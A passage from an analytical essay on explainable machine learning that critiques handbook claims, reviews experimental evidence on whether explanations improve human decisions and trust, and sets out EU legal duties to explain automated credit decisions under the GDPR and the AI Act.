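The analyst then has to choose which factors to put first. Cholesterol has the largest effect per unit, but its unit is large. Blood pressure is measured in much smaller units and varies by many of them between patients. Masís therefore multiplies each weight by the standard deviation of its input, a measure of how much that input typically varies. Systolic blood pressure then ranks first at 0.94, followed by age at 0.34 and cholesterol at 0.33. Both rankings describe the same model accurately, but the minister would probably spend money differently depending on which one she saw.

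Masís drops the minus signs before ranking the inputs, and describes the resulting table as an approximation of risk factors from high to low. Five of the table's ten inputs have negative weights, including smoking and alcohol. In the model, smokers have odds of disease about 12% lower than otherwise similar non-smokers, and drinkers about 19% lower. A minister who saw smoking in a table of risk factors would assume that it raised the odds. A campaign against smoking would still be a good idea, but this model doesn't provide evidence for one. Masís warns that patients reported their own smoking and may have lied, which is one possible reason for the odd result.

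The minister also asked which factors the ministry could address. Age is second in the table but can't be changed, so the minister's list should leave it out or mark it as fixed. Even for the remaining factors, the weights don't measure what would happen if a patient changed their habits, because they only describe differences between patients in the data.

Wording can fail even when there is only one input, as it did when Masís reversed the units in the first edition's height and weight example. His fitted equation is:

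predicted weight in pounds = −106.03 + 3.43 × height in inches

If his sentence about it were right, a person ten pounds heavier than her friend would be nearly three feet taller. Swapping the two units would fix the sentence. Finding inches per pound would require fitting a new line, because height and weight are only moderately correlated (0.56 in his data). From the figures he prints, its slope would be about 0.09 inches per pound.

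A few paragraphs later, he imagines someone 71 inches tall for whom the model predicted 134 pounds. His equation gives about 138 pounds for that height and 134 for 70 inches. Neither slip affects the model, and the code is fine. People make mistakes like these when they put a calculation into words, and a data scientist can catch them by running the model on the case described.

The second edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* keeps the height and weight example, and in the following chapter Masís correctly states the direction of cholesterol's effect.

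### How LinkedIn turned scores into sentences

Someone who has to explain thousands of predictions a week can't write each explanation by hand. Munn and Pitman present LinkedIn's CrystalCandle as an example of software that writes them automatically. LinkedIn sells companies slots for advertising jobs, and a model predicts which customers are likely to buy more when they renew. In the example, the model gave a customer a score of 0.85, in the top 2%. Munn and Pitman print the model's most important inputs next to the text a salesperson reads.

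| Input | Importance score | Text for the salesperson |
|---|---|---|
| `paid_job_s4` | 0.030 | "Paid job posts changed from 10 to 15 (+50%) in the last month." |
| `job_view_s4` | 0.013 | "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." |
| `hire_cntr_s3` | 0.011 | |
| `conn_cmp_s4` | 0.009 | |

The two sentences appear below a statement that the account is "extremely likely to upsell", more likely than 98% of accounts, and that this "is driven by" the two changes.

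The text is much easier to read than the scores, and a salesperson could bring up either fact in a phone call. But it leaves out the relative weights. Paid job posts mattered more than twice as much to this prediction as views did (0.030 against 0.013), yet they look equally important in the text because both show "+50%". Those percentages measure how much the customer's figures changed, not how much they mattered to the model. If paid posts had gone from 10 to 11, the salesperson would have read "+10%" next to the most important input and "+50%" next to a less important one.

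Yang and colleagues write that the software builds these sentences from templates. Data scientists write the templates by hand, with gaps for the old value, the new value and the percentage change, and group related inputs under readable names. The importance scores determine only which sentences appear and in what order. A sentence that covers several inputs gets the highest score among them.

As a result, the sentence may describe a change that had no effect on the model's prediction. The model received two figures for views per job, one for last month and one for the month before, and the score of 0.013 belongs to last month's figure. The template adds the comparison between them. If a customer's views had stayed at 300 in both months, last month's figure might have received the same score, in which case the 50% rise would not have affected the prediction.

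"Driven by" is also too strong for numbers this small. If the importance scores are on the same scale as the prediction, the two inputs together contribute 0.043 to a score of 0.85. The model uses more than 100 inputs, and the rest of the score comes from the others and from the method's starting point. Salespeople may also hear "driven by" as a claim that the customer will buy more because her job posts are getting more views, but the software's output is evidence only about the model's score.

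This version would be almost as readable: "The model ranks this account above 98% of others. The input with the most weight was last month's number of paid job posts (15, up from 10). Views per job (300, up from 200) came second, with less than half as much weight." It keeps the weights and makes no claim about why the customer would buy.

Yang and colleagues suggest using the same software to tell credit card applicants why a lender rejected them. For the woman at the bank, the template might produce a statement that she was refused because her debts rose from $20,000 to $30,000. She would reasonably conclude that her recent borrowing had hurt her, and an applicant who had owed $30,000 for years would conclude that debt was not the problem. Both could be wrong if the model uses only the current total. Such an error matters more in a refusal letter, which United States law regulates, than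 in a tip for a salesperson.

### Questions after delivery

The last step is to find out what the recipients made of the explanation. Munn and Pitman imagine a data scientist who has worked hard on a set of images with the influential pixels highlighted and expects praise. Her audience asks whether the explanation is accurate, what it means for one pixel to be brighter than another, and what would happen without the highlighted pixels. They also ask why the method highlighted these pixels instead of the ones they consider important, and whether she could do the same for the entire dataset.

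Munn and Pitman call these questions valid but hard to answer, and add that the answers may not help the audience understand what it originally wanted to know. The data scientist can find out what happens without the highlighted pixels by covering them and running the model again. If the prediction doesn't change, she also learns something about the explanation's accuracy. She can answer the question about brightness by defining the score, which she could have done in the caption. The fourth question is the hardest, because either the method or the audience could be wrong about what the model uses.

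For this reason, the audience's questions are more useful than a satisfaction survey. Asking what would happen without the pixels suggests an experiment, and a data scientist who writes such questions down will have a list of tests to run. Munn and Pitman recommend caution when using explanations for high-risk or safety-critical systems because so many of these questions remain open.

Their seventh chapter, *Interacting with Explainable AI*, compares a model without explanations to a colleague who takes a task into another room, returns with the answer and leaves without responding to anything. They write that explanation starts a two-way but very limited dialogue between the system and its users. At LinkedIn, the useful dialogue was between data scientists and sales staff. Yang and colleagues report that the sentence "Distinct countries of job posts changed value" confused the sales staff,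 because it could have meant the countries where viewers of the posts lived or those where the employer was hiring. The data scientists held several working sessions with the sales staff, found out which meaning was correct and rewrote the description. CrystalCandle could not have detected the problem, because it had filled in the template correctly.

In a passage from LinkedIn that Munn and Pitman quote, the sales staff had also asked why one customer scored higher than another, and for a way to check the reasoning against their own knowledge. The printed sentences partly meet the second request but not the first, because they compare the customer with herself a month earlier, not with another customer.

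### The business case

The handbooks also give readers arguments for spending time on all this. Masís lists four benefits: better decisions, more trusted brands, more ethical conduct and higher profits. The same list introduces the corresponding section of the second edition, Packt's *A business case for interpretability*. He presents the four as a virtuous cycle in which understanding a model helps a company fix its mistakes, fewer mistakes bring more trust, and trust brings more customers.

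The first link, between explaining a model and improving it, is the strongest. Masís gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes snow for road because both are light in colour. Engineers who know this can add winter photographs to the training data instead of guessing at a fix from the error rate alone. O'Reilly's *Explainable AI*, a chapter from another of the publisher's books, similarly emphasises explanation as a way to monitor and improve models.

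His evidence about trust is weaker. He cites Boeing after the failures of the 737 MAX and Facebook after the 2016 presidential election, but acknowledges that people, not models, made most of the decisions. These cases show that a loss of trust is expensive, but not that explaining a model would prevent one. His suggested remedies could also reduce profits, at least at first. Facebook might show less offensive material "even if this means making less money", and Tesla might delay its cars to check them for vulnerabilities. These may well be the right decisions, but they would surprise a manager who approved the work because of the promised profits.

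For other authors, the main benefit is adoption. Bhattacharya presents explanation as part of how companies can increase the use of AI despite growing concern about it. In its description of Varshney's book, Manning promises greater uptake among users and better management of legal risks. Munn and Pitman report that LinkedIn's sales teams were not going to use the model's scores until they came with reasons. They also cite the consultancy PwC, which built a system to estimate car insurance claims and identified possible efficiency savings of 29%. That figure is PwC's own projection for full use of models that were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

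LinkedIn has better evidence, though not about explanations alone. Yang and colleagues showed sales staff the alerts for a random 70% of eligible accounts. Those accounts went on to spend about $65,700 on average, compared with $32,600 for the rest, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But for the other accounts, staff saw neither the recommendation nor the reasons for it, so the gain may have come simply from telling them whom to call.

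Adoption is also a poor goal for an explanation when the model is bad. If the bank's model penalises applicants for their postcode, a good explanation should make the loan officer less willing to use it. Munn and Pitman also describe a five-year programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA's aim allowed for bad models, because it wanted users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners. An insurer that abandoned a faulty model because of an accurate explanation would have met that aim, even without any efficiency savings.

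## Do people who receive these explanations make better decisions?

The handbooks' business case depends on the testable claim that people who receive explanations will trust a model more, use it more and make better decisions. More trust or use doesn't guarantee better decisions, because an explanation can make someone trust a wrong prediction.

Suppose the bank gives a loan officer 100 old applications whose outcomes it already knows, and its model predicts 80 of them correctly. Without explanations, she follows the model on 70 of its correct predictions and 10 of its 20 mistakes. She overrules the other 10 mistakes, so she gets 80 applications right. With explanations, she follows it on 75 correct predictions and 15 mistakes. She agrees with the model 90 times instead of 80, and would probably report more trust in it, but she still gets 80 right. If the bank measured only her trust in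 the model or how often she followed it, the bank would count the explanations as a success.

### What PwC and LinkedIn measured

Munn and Pitman present PwC's projected 29% efficiency saving as a benefit of explainability, but most of it would probably come from the models themselves. PwC's *How AI helps insurance claims estimators boost efficiency*, an undated page on its website, describes three models. One detects the damage in a photograph of a car, another identifies the affected parts, and a third retrieves pictures of similar vehicles for comparison. An estimator could save time with all three without seeing an explanation. PwC also writes that showing how the model reached its predictions "greatly increased trust", but it gives no survey results, usage figures or comparison with estimators who saw the predictions alone.

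LinkedIn has better evidence. Munn and Pitman claim that sales teams wouldn't use the scores without reasons. LinkedIn itself makes a milder claim. It calls the approach very useful and reports that, in focus groups, scores alone "weren't the most helpful tool".

LinkedIn originally sent its sales staff alerts based on fixed rules, such as flagging a customer whose views per job had risen by more than 10%. Yang and colleagues compared how often staff clicked on these alerts and on newer ones with explanations over three months. Staff selling learning products clicked on 5.9% of the explained alerts they saw and 2.4% of the rule-based ones. In the recruitment business, the figures were 2.3% and 1.7%. Both differences are statistically significant, but the explained alerts also used a new predictive model, so staff may have clicked more because the recommendations were better. The team also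 asked a small group of salespeople how helpful the new alerts were, and the ten who replied gave an average rating of 3.5 out of 5.

*Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes a larger test of a LinkedIn system that ranks customers by how much more or less they are likely to spend at renewal. Each salesperson saw scores with explanations for a random half of their accounts and no scores for the other half. Across all salespeople, each group had about 4,500 accounts. Among salespeople who looked at the scores at least once, renewal sales relative to target after six months were 8.08% higher for accounts with scores than for those without.

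Like LinkedIn's earlier test of account spending, this one can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the scores, because no accounts had scores without explanations. The paper also gives no confidence interval or p-value for the 8.08%.

The figure may be too high even for the package as a whole, because the same salespeople handled accounts with and without scores. A salesperson who spent an extra hour on a promising account with a score may have taken that hour from an account without one, which would widen the gap without raising total sales.

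Jena and colleagues considered showing randomised, distorted scores for the control accounts as a placebo, but thought that would be less fair to staff. Showing the real scores without reasons would have avoided the distortion and isolated the effect of the explanations.

They report a further gain of 20.4% for 280 salespeople who went from occasional to regular use of the scores, compared with 596 who remained occasional users. They matched the two groups on region, length of service, account size and other factors. But the salespeople chose how often to use the scores, and those who became regular users may also have been more motivated to sell.

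### Experiments with a prediction-only group

Measuring the effect of an explanation requires comparing a group that sees the AI's prediction with an explanation to a group that sees only the prediction. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran user studies of this kind on three datasets. They had noticed that earlier studies found gains from explanations only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team of person and AI. In such cases, people improve by agreeing with the AI more often, so even a meaningless explanation would help if it were persuasive.

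They therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Working with the AI improved accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, as happened with the loan officer in the example.

Data scientists can misread explanations too. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using SHAP and a readable additive model, and surveyed another 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. So handbook readers who are learning to explain models to others may misunderstand the explanations.

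These two studies are several years old, but the broader evidence available in 2026 supports the same conclusion. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set options and researchers counted their correct answers. The comparisons between AI with and without explanations included about 7,700 participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much accuracy typically varies between participants.

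| Comparison | Effect on accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, example-based explanations only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If participants' accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points, AI with explanations would add about 5 points over no help, and the explanations would account for less than 1 of those. A vendor could truthfully cite the first row as evidence that explained AI improves decisions, but most of that benefit comes from the AI's predictions.

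Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias by checking, among other things, how the researchers assigned people to groups and whether they excluded many participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero, in those with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

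Some studies report gains, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). Even with an average effect close to zero, explanations could help in some settings and do nothing, or some harm, in others. Given Haag's results, a company shouldn't assume that they will help in its own setting.

The table also doesn't show that any one type of explanation works better than the others. Only feature attributions have a statistically significant effect, but the differences between the three types could easily be due to chance.

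We can also learn little from these experiments about the woman whom the bank refused. The participants classified cases, whereas she has to decide whether to appeal, pay off some debt or apply elsewhere. The result for counterfactuals is especially hard to apply to her. Knowing that $10,000 less debt would have got her approved could help her plan her next application, even if a similar statement doesn't help a participant judge whether a stranger will repay. A study of applicants would need to measure whether they appealed when they had good grounds, or whether the changes they made led to approval.

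### Trust

Explanations have a clearer connection with trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. The correlation is statistically significant but modest. Squared, it implies that explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

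A correlation of 0.20 converts to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times Haag's figure for accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two reviews cover different studies, and the correlation doesn't prove that explanations caused the trust. But the gap between the two figures is what we would expect if explanations often persuade people without helping them tell good predictions from bad ones.

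Most of the studies that Atf and Lewis combined used questionnaires to measure how much people trust a system, not whether it deserves their trust. Atf and Lewis define trust to include both "trust enforcement", in which a developer presents selected facts to make people trust a system, and "trust empowerment", in which people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves. The loan officer's confidence in the model's 20 mistakes would therefore count as trust, as would her confidence in its 80 correct predictions.

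Trust can also come from sources other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their individual carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the tool's data, calculations and limitations, but this information did little to change their experience or their intention to use the tool. They trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit, an advantage a bank can't get by improving its SHAP plots.

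### Who uses explanations in companies?

Engineers seem to be the main users of explanations, although the handbooks emphasise explanations for managers, customers and regulators. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) studied how organisations use these methods. It found that most deployments served machine learning engineers, who used explanations to debug their own models, and that few served the people affected by the models.

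Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* Seven named end users as an audience for their explanations, and eight named engineers or other technical staff; one person named both. Half of these practitioners therefore want to reach people outside the technical team, as the books recommend.

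Ten of the 14 practitioners described communicating with non-technical people as a challenge. Five of the seven who explain models to end users reported having no standard practice for doing so, but so did four of the eight with technical audiences. SHAP and LIME appear mainly as tools for explaining models to technical and legal staff. For other audiences, practitioners tend to build their own tools, such as custom dashboards, and one said the biggest challenge was the lack of ready-made ones.

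Some interviewees also had reasons to limit what they explain. One had worked on detecting car insurance fraud, where explaining in detail why a claim looked suspicious could teach fraudsters how to avoid detection. Seven said that greater explainability often means lower accuracy, though Hall and Gill declared in 2019 that this trade-off no longer held.

The researchers interviewed fourteen people, whom they found through personal contacts and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common any of this is. But they fit with Bhatt and colleagues' findings, and they suggest that engineers are the main users partly because other people struggle to understand the output of the best-known tools.

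It is also easier to check whether an explanation has helped an engineer. The X-ray team knew its saliency map had helped when the retrained model did better in hospitals. LinkedIn also has an internal tool that, according to Munn and Pitman, lets data scientists change a model's inputs and see how its predictions respond. Engineers can test what they learn this way on the model itself, whereas the value of an explanation to a salesperson or a loan officer depends on what that person does with it.

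### Could better design and evaluation help?

A handbook author could reply that many experiments have tested bad explanations, and that readers who follow the books' advice will do better. Munn and Pitman say they want to teach readers to evaluate explanations as well as produce them. But they also list unsolved problems, including how to show that an explanation is correct and how to build tools that let recipients explore it. They write that none of the research on these problems is widely enough accepted for them to recommend it with confidence.

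Some evidence suggests that the design of an explanation affects how well people decide. Haag cites a study of medical image classification in which people who saw why the model had made a prediction performed better, and reported much less mental effort, than people who saw more demanding explanations, such as how the model worked in general. In an investment task, however, explanations of why the model had made a prediction changed how much weight people gave to different information, and their decisions sometimes got worse.

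Haag suggests that explanations help when their form suits the task, an idea known as cognitive fit. This is plausible and would explain the difference between the two studies, but his meta-analysis did not test it.

One of his other results suggests that the design of explanations has made little difference so far. Of the 68 comparisons between explained and unexplained AI, five accounted for most of the variation. Without those five, the average effect was 0.10 and the remaining results differed little more than chance would predict. If good design had already produced large gains, the results would probably vary more. Better designs may still exist, either among the unusual results or among ideas nobody has tested.

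The books' advice to evaluate explanations is sound, but detecting a small benefit requires many participants. A bank would need about 1,900 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, compared with about 63 in each for an effect of 0.5. A bank with 40 loan officers could detect only a very large benefit this way, though it would need fewer people if it compared each officer's decisions with and without explanations.

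The bank could use old applications with known outcomes, include enough cases that the model got wrong, and show explanations with only half of the predictions. It should count separately how often officers follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. LinkedIn wouldn't need old cases. Its test had about 9,000 accounts, enough for a third group in which staff saw only the scores.

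## What does European law require, and do the books state it correctly?

A bank whose tests show no benefit from explanations may still be legally required to give them to applicants it rejects. The handbooks often cite the law as a reason to learn their techniques. They most often cite the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's general law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018.

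In *Hands-On Explainable AI (XAI) with Python*, Rothman opens his chapter on counterfactuals by saying that the GDPR "states that an automatic process acting on personal data must be explained". This is too broad. A streaming service that picks films from someone's viewing history runs an automatic process on personal data, but it doesn't normally have to explain each recommendation. Rothman adds that if a plaintiff wants an explanation, "the editor of the AI system must justify its output". But the duty falls on what the GDPR calls the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which may not have written the software. A person can also ask for an explanation without becoming a plaintiff. Rothman refers readers to his second chapter for the legal obligations, so this passage may be shorthand for a fuller account there.

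In the first chapter of his Packt book, Bhattacharya lists the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act among "regulatory bodies" that have expressed concern about unexplained AI, but both are laws. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and courts interpret it, so a reader who wants to know what it requires has to look at their decisions as well as the text. Bhattacharya also calls explainable AI the most effective practice for addressing "all regulatory requirements on algorithmic transparency, risk mitigation, and a fallback plan". But a fallback plan sets out what the organisation will do when its model fails, and no explanation technique can decide that. Later in the chapter he writes, more carefully, that the techniques "try to ensure" that models comply.

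Manning, the publisher of *Interpretable AI*, makes the largest promise. It advertises techniques that "ensure compliance with legal requirements" and says readers will learn to build "GDPR-compliant" systems. Thampi may claim less in the book itself.

### What the GDPR gives an applicant

Suppose the bank that refused the woman a loan is in the European Union. Under the GDPR, it must tell her certain things without being asked. Article 13 lists them for data it collects from her, and Article 14 for data it gets elsewhere. Article 15 lists what she can request. All three lists include "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for her.

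The three articles require this information "at least" for the decisions that Article 22 covers, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. If the bank's software refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, the woman's case almost certainly qualifies, since the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. If a loan officer considers each application and regularly departs from the score, her case probably doesn't qualify.

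A bank can't always avoid the duty to explain by having an outside agency calculate the score. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an agency's automated credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The agency then owes the explanation, even if someone at the bank formally takes the final decision. Richard de la Tour (2024) summarises the ruling in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

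Article 22 allows these decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Such a right appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the articles but doesn't create duties. This led to a long dispute over whether the right exists. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wrote in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to explanation. Others argued that a right to contest a decision is of little use to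 someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The question was still open when Rothman and Bhattacharya published their books in 2020 and 2022, and their statements were more confident than the law allowed.

### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the dispute in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. According to the judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more, but it refused, citing trade secrets. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the agency, which still disclosed nothing further. CK then tried to have the ruling enforced,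 and the Vienna court that heard her case asked the Court of Justice what exactly the agency had to give her.

Being told that the factors had "equal weighting" would not tell the applicant which one led to her rejection. Suppose the company scored her age, sex and address out of 100 and required an average of 65. If she scored 90, 85 and 5, her average would be 60, and she would fail because of her low address score.

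The explanation also seemed to be untrue. The information the company sent CK showed very good credit standing, but the refusal was based on a profile that rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court therefore wanted to know whether she had a right to information she could check. Its expert thought she needed the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. He also wanted the company to produce at least 25 comparable profiles from the same period, so that someone could check whether it had applied the same rule to everyone.

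The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of its result. It reached this conclusion in three steps:

- It compared the language versions of "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some stress that the information must be useful or relevant, others that it must be important, and the Czech and Polish words for "logic" can mean "procedure" and "principles". The Court treated these meanings as complementary.
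- It read the phrase together with Article 12, which requires controllers to communicate in a concise, intelligible and accessible form.
- It considered the purpose. People who don't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it, so the rights in Article 22 would fall short without an explanation.

The right therefore rests on a binding article, with Recital 71 as support. Rothman's sentence is closer to the law now than when he wrote it, although the conditions in Article 22 still apply.

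The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, however complex they are. Under the English version of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data went into the decision. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The press release isn't binding, but the ruling supports the longer wording, because a list of inputs wouldn't explain the procedure.

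Sending CK a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert had wanted her to have the formula, but he was concerned mainly with how she could verify the result, and the Court with whether she could understand it. The Court did not adopt his list as a minimum, so CK has a right to a true explanation but can't necessarily check it herself.

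Its wording nevertheless requires an explanation to be faithful as well as clear. A letter that satisfied CK but described a different calculation would fail. The templated refusal letter that attributed the refusal to a rise in debt, when the model used only the current total, would probably fail too. The output of post-hoc methods describes an approximation of the model or a chosen comparison, so someone also has to establish that it matches the model well enough.

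The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the imaginary calculation, the company could tell her that an address rated 20 or more would have brought her average up to 65. The Court left that judgement to the national court and did not say that such a statement is always enough, or that a company must use one.

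A company that claims information is a trade secret must still show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person should see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparable profiles. The Court found an Austrian provision incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever access would compromise a trade secret.

### Why counterfactuals appeal

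Eight years before the judgment, Wachter and colleagues proposed something very close to the Court's suggestion. A person affected by a decision might want to understand why it went against her, find grounds to contest it, or learn what she would have to change to succeed next time. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, which may involve millions of variables and a company may want to keep secret.

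The paper's alternative is the counterfactual explanation. It takes the form "The model returned a score *p* because the inputs had the values *v₁*, *v₂* and so on. If they had been *v₁′*, *v₂′* and so on, it would have returned *p′*." The best counterfactual, which the paper calls the "closest possible world", changes the inputs as little as possible while still reaching the desired result.

Counterfactual explanations suit the handbooks well. To produce one, a data scientist needs only to be able to run the model, and she can put the resulting sentence in a letter. Anyone with access to the model can check the explanation by entering the changed values, so within its limited scope it is more reliable than a simplified model of the kind LIME produces. Wachter and colleagues doubt that people without technical training can interpret those simplified models. They also note that such models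 trade off accuracy, simplicity and the range of cases covered, and say they know of no work on explaining these limits to a lay audience.

Counterfactuals serve the third of these aims best. The woman who needed $10,000 less debt knows one way to qualify, provided the bank keeps the same model until she reapplies. They help her contest the decision only if they mention the input that the bank got wrong. She could spot the mistake from the letter if the bank had recorded her debt as $30,000 when it was $20,000, but not if the mistake was in her employment history.

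There is also usually more than one way to reach the desired result. Suppose the woman earns $60,000 and owes $30,000, and the bank would have approved her with either $10,000 less debt or $12,000 more income. The change in debt is smaller in dollars, but larger as a percentage (33% compared with 20% for income). Someone at the bank has to choose how to measure the size of a change, and could choose a measure that keeps an awkward input, such as her postcode, out of the letter.

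Wachter and colleagues recognise that a single counterfactual may point to a fact that is accurate but that the person can't change, and they recommend offering several different ones. An unchangeable input may still be worth disclosing. CK couldn't change her date of birth, but if she learned that it had decided her case, she could ask whether the company was entitled to use it.

The paper's proposal goes beyond the GDPR, which the paper argues offers "little support" for any of the three aims. It calls for companies to provide counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a person was involved and whether or not the effects were significant. A data scientist who follows this advice will therefore sometimes do more than the law requires. But a counterfactual alone may not be enough to meet the duty to explain a procedure, which the Court has since recognised.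 The proposal is also not a reason to skip investigating the model for her own purposes, since the paper describes interpretability as very important and something people should pursue.

### What legal experts made of the explanations

The Court did not examine a SHAP plot, but in *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of this kind to people who work on AI and law. They invented a case in which a bank's automated system decides on credit applications and generated several types of explanation for it, including SHAP values and contrastive explanations. They collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews, then analysed the responses using grounded theory, a method that builds its categories from participants' answers instead of starting with a hypothesis.

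The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. Results were mixed on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR, and the researchers could not say that any one method did. The experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether an explanation would help someone exercise her rights. The study also raises a conflict of interest, since the bank chooses and produces an explanation that the applicant may use against it.

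Nine questionnaires can't be used to predict how a court would rule, and the researchers selected the participants deliberately, so their views may not be typical even of lawyers in the field. The result about comprehension is still worrying, because if people who work on AI law struggled with these explanations, most applicants would probably find them harder. The study covered only the GDPR, mainly Article 22 and Recital 71. It left out national laws, although those of France and Hungary include an explicit right to explanation.

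State and colleagues add that their conclusions also apply to interpretable models, which Hall and Gill advise readers to prefer. A data scientist can understand a decision tree with 40 rules, but printing all 40 in a letter would closely resemble the detailed description of every step that the Court considered inadequate. She would still have to select the rules that applied to the applicant and put them into plain words.

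### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, adds two separate duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these systems are products, or parts of products, that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, and the Act covers them through Annex I. Others have uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment. The Act calls whoever develops a system, or has it developed, the provider, and whoever uses it the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model and uses it is both provider and deployer.

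Article 13 protects deployers by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and limitations. If the bank buys its model, its loan officers should benefit, but the applicant can't use Article 13 to demand anything.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives a person the right to obtain from an AI system's deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

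Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 doesn't depend on the decision being solely automated, so it can help an applicant whose case a loan officer decided after looking at the score. How far it helps is less certain, because Article 86 refers to a decision taken "on the basis of" the output, while Recital 171, in the version Springlex publishes, says "based mainly" on it. The recital also limits the right to cases where EU law doesn't already provide one. Since the Court has found a right to explanation in the GDPR for solely automated decisions, Article 86 will probably matter most when a person also takes part.

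*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026), and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

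| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Controller | Provider | Deployer |
| Who receives it | The person the decision concerns | Deployer | The person the decision affects |
| Main condition | Solely automated decision with significant effects | High-risk system | Decision with significant effects, based on output from an Annex III system |
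| What they receive | The procedure and principles actually applied | What they need to interpret and use the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2026, read literally |

Article 86 should apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because the amendments don't change it and it belongs to a different chapter from the postponed requirements. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) also notes that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their application dates. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027. An applicant could argue that Article 86 covers credit assessment simply because Annex III lists it. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk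 until the classification rules apply.

The bank could also cite the amended Article 111, under which the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption covers deployers as well as providers. A private bank that put its credit model into service in 2026 and never significantly redesigned it might therefore owe no explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. The bank's GDPR duties would be unaffected, which is a good reason for data scientists to start with the GDPR.

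The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the AI Act amendments as part of a package that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025. Another proposal from the same day would amend the GDPR, according to *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained* (2026). That proposal has no legal effect unless the EU's legislators adopt it, but anyone drafting refusal letters should check its status and read the current Article 22 before relying on a book's summary.

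### Which duties can a technique help with?

Software can help with some of these duties and is irrelevant to others.

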